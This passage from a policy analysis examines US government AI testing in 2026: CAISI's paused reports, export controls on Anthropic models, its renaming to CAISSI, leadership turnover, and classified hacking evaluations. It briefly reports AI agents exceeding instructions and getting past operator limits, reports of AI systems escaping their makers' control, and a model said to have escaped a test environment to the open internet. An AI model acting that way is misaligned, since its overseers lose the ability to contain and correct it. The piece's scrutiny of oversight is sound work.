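On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

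The center didn't stop publishing altogether. These documents came out under its name, or through a partnership with it, between July and November:

| Date | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | Test results |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the British institute | Test results |
| October 16 | Practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
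| October 28 | DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, from the company Scale AI | Testing tool |
| November 24 | Practices for measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps a person do something | Draft guidance |

So the pause either didn't cover Chinese models or allowed exceptions. CAISI dated the GLM-5.2 assessment July 8, and NIST (2026) released it nine days later. The gap could reflect an extra review or the usual delays.

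After July, the center published methods and guidance but apparently no more results. NIST's news list in early December included no later assessment of a particular model. This is only moderate evidence that the center stopped publishing results, because the list also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is a little too strong because the center published guidance in October.

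The public had also seen few results on American models before the halt, because since 2024 these had appeared mainly as comparisons in reports on Chinese models. Still, the comparison in the July report was more informative about the risks of American models than any American report published that summer. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, with the American models' outer safeguards switched off.

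Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained in August that CAISI no longer reported whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the president had requested this in his own AI Action Plan. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in May, before the June instruction, had already covered only capability and cost, so the center may have dropped the subject for its own reasons.

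Khanna also asked why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. If CAISI did remove them, outsiders lost access to the terms of the tests as well as the results.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

In mid-June, the government used a different legal route, export controls, to restrict models from the American developer Anthropic. Export controls limit who may receive sensitive technology, and US law can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about GLM-5.2, reports that the government limited access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Both accounts may be right, because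 a company that can't check every customer's citizenship may have to suspend access for everyone. The government lifted the controls in July.

Executive Order 14409 didn't prevent this. Trump's ban on licensing applied only to the section on frontier models, and another clause left agencies' existing legal powers intact. Developers deciding whether to join the voluntary framework now knew that the government could restrict a model by other means.

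The part testing played is much less clear. The government can't have based the controls on the finished version of the new classified tests, because agencies had until August 1 to develop them and it had lifted the controls by then. CAISI had been working with Anthropic since 2024, so CAISI's unpublished results may have prompted the controls. Anthropic's own warnings could also have prompted them, since the company had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The reason may also have been partly political. Earlier in the year, according to Gizmodo, the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

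Showing that an assessment changed a deployment here would require a test result from before the restriction and a decision that relied on it. Knowing why the government lifted the controls, and whether it would have treated another company's model with similar scores the same way, would also help. If Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and government testers confirmed that they worked, this would be the best example so far of a test with consequences. If the two sides just reached a deal, the episode shows that the government had leverage but is little evidence about its testing.

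### An unpublished framework and a new name

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at about the time the order required. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was complete and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details about its contents. The companies presumably learned what the government wanted from them, but the public can't tell how the agencies resolved the order's ambiguities or which developers take part.

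In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. Short and Toffel found that the industrial facilities they studied kept such promises better when they were closely watched.

On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve that term for machines far more capable than people, but the government now uses it for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* mentions the order in connection with a new presidential task force. Within a day, NIST had retitled its long-standing web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017).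 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The renaming left the center's tasks almost unchanged. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is still supposed to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security. It could publish these evaluations, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

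The October guidance also shows that the new name describes the work poorly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past limits set by its operator. It recommends ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring agents for unexpected activity, keeping evidence and strengthening containment before restarting them. The mandate's focus on "demonstrable" risks did not exclude loss of control, and by autumn 2026 real incidents had occurred. The agencies also advise companies to notify the government of such incidents and to share information about them with the public, although CAISSI had apparently stopped publishing its own test results.

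### Who runs the center

By August, the center had lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, served only four days in April, and Khanna writes that many people blame the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Chris Fall left in July after three months. Khanna asks why the White House "ousted" both directors, but writes elsewhere in the same letter that Fall resigned. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* also describes Fall as stepping down. Arvind Raman became the center's acting head while remaining director of NIST, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

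Meanwhile, control was moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October 12 report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Citing two former government officials, it reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The plan may have changed, or the two reports may describe different stages of it.

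Cairncross reportedly helped stop CAISI's reports in June and was due to supervise some of its senior staff by October. According to the same Reuters report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited him and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier, around April. If the two White House officials were already involved by May 1, they didn't stop the center from publishing its unwelcome finding about DeepSeek V4's lower cost. That one finding is some evidence, though not proof, that White House involvement doesn't automatically lead to flattering results.

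### The four tests applied to classified testing

The classified tests cover only hacking, but CAISSI can still test for biological and chemical risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the DualChem benchmark is meant to help government agencies do so. Outsiders can't learn which models the NSA has designated as covered or which developers refused to take part. Publishing a list of the designated models, even without scores, would resolve much of the uncertainty about coverage.

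CAISI's July reports contain real evidence, so there is little doubt that the government can produce it. It is not known whether the classified tests do so too. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the tests, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA may be able to make up for these losses with its own experts. The published order doesn't specify how many people will run the tests or how long a test has to last.

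The testers are independent of the developers but not of the government's other interests. Three days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry so that national security staff can widely use the most advanced models. The NSA therefore judges models that its own employees may want to use. This could make its testers more careful, because any flaws would affect them too, or more reluctant to upset a supplier.

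Secrecy makes the consequences of the tests the hardest part to assess. A classified result may already have led a developer to delay a model, or a power company to fix a serious flaw. If so, the process has more substance than outsiders can see. But agencies may also be sending their findings to developers who then release their models as planned. The public record fits both possibilities equally well. The export controls prove that the government can act, but not that it does so in response to test results.

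### Reasons for secrecy and a proposal for outside assessors

The new arrangement has real strengths. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish, praises the NSA's "world-class" expertise in cybersecurity. NSA testers can draw on secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack computers, and they can build tests around unfixed software flaws. Publishing such a test would help attackers and would also ruin the test, because the answers could end up in the next model's training data. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also aim just below a public threshold.

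Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought that closeness to the White House could also give a small, poorly funded center more prominence and perhaps more money. Testers whose findings reach the president's advisers quickly may have more influence than those who publish a good report that nobody in power reads.

Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, where government researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and set national safety standards. So far, public evidence shows that findings are missing, not that they have been altered, but changes would be very hard to detect without the reports.

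Honest mistakes are probably a more common danger than political interference. Readers could spot the inconsistent scores in the two joint reports of 2024 only because both were public. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking, but Khanna cites researchers who reported in August that the model had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. These outsiders could discover this because they had access to the model. When an American model hasn't been released, hardly anyone outside the company and the government can look for what the testers missed.

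A threshold makes small errors matter more. Suppose a model counts as covered if it solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and its true success rate is 55%. If the tasks are independent, it will fall short by chance about one time in five. A longer test, or a second team running its own tests, would catch many of these cases.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, proposes a compromise. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers, non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The security agencies would still make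 the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because nobody can tell why one company gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

This would address unchecked errors without revealing how an attack works. The Federation admits that an additional assessor takes time and money but considers both manageable. Time could be harder to find than money if the assessor had to finish within the same 30 days. The centers would also not be fully independent, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. They would be freer to criticize Anthropic or OpenAI than to tell the NSA that it had set the wrong threshold.

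The public might also learn nothing from classified reviews unless the government published at least a summary, such as how many models it had tested and how many developers had changed something as a result. Britain already publishes trends without naming most of the models, and CAISI's July reports gave scores without attack instructions. Even one page of such figures a year would give Congress something to check.
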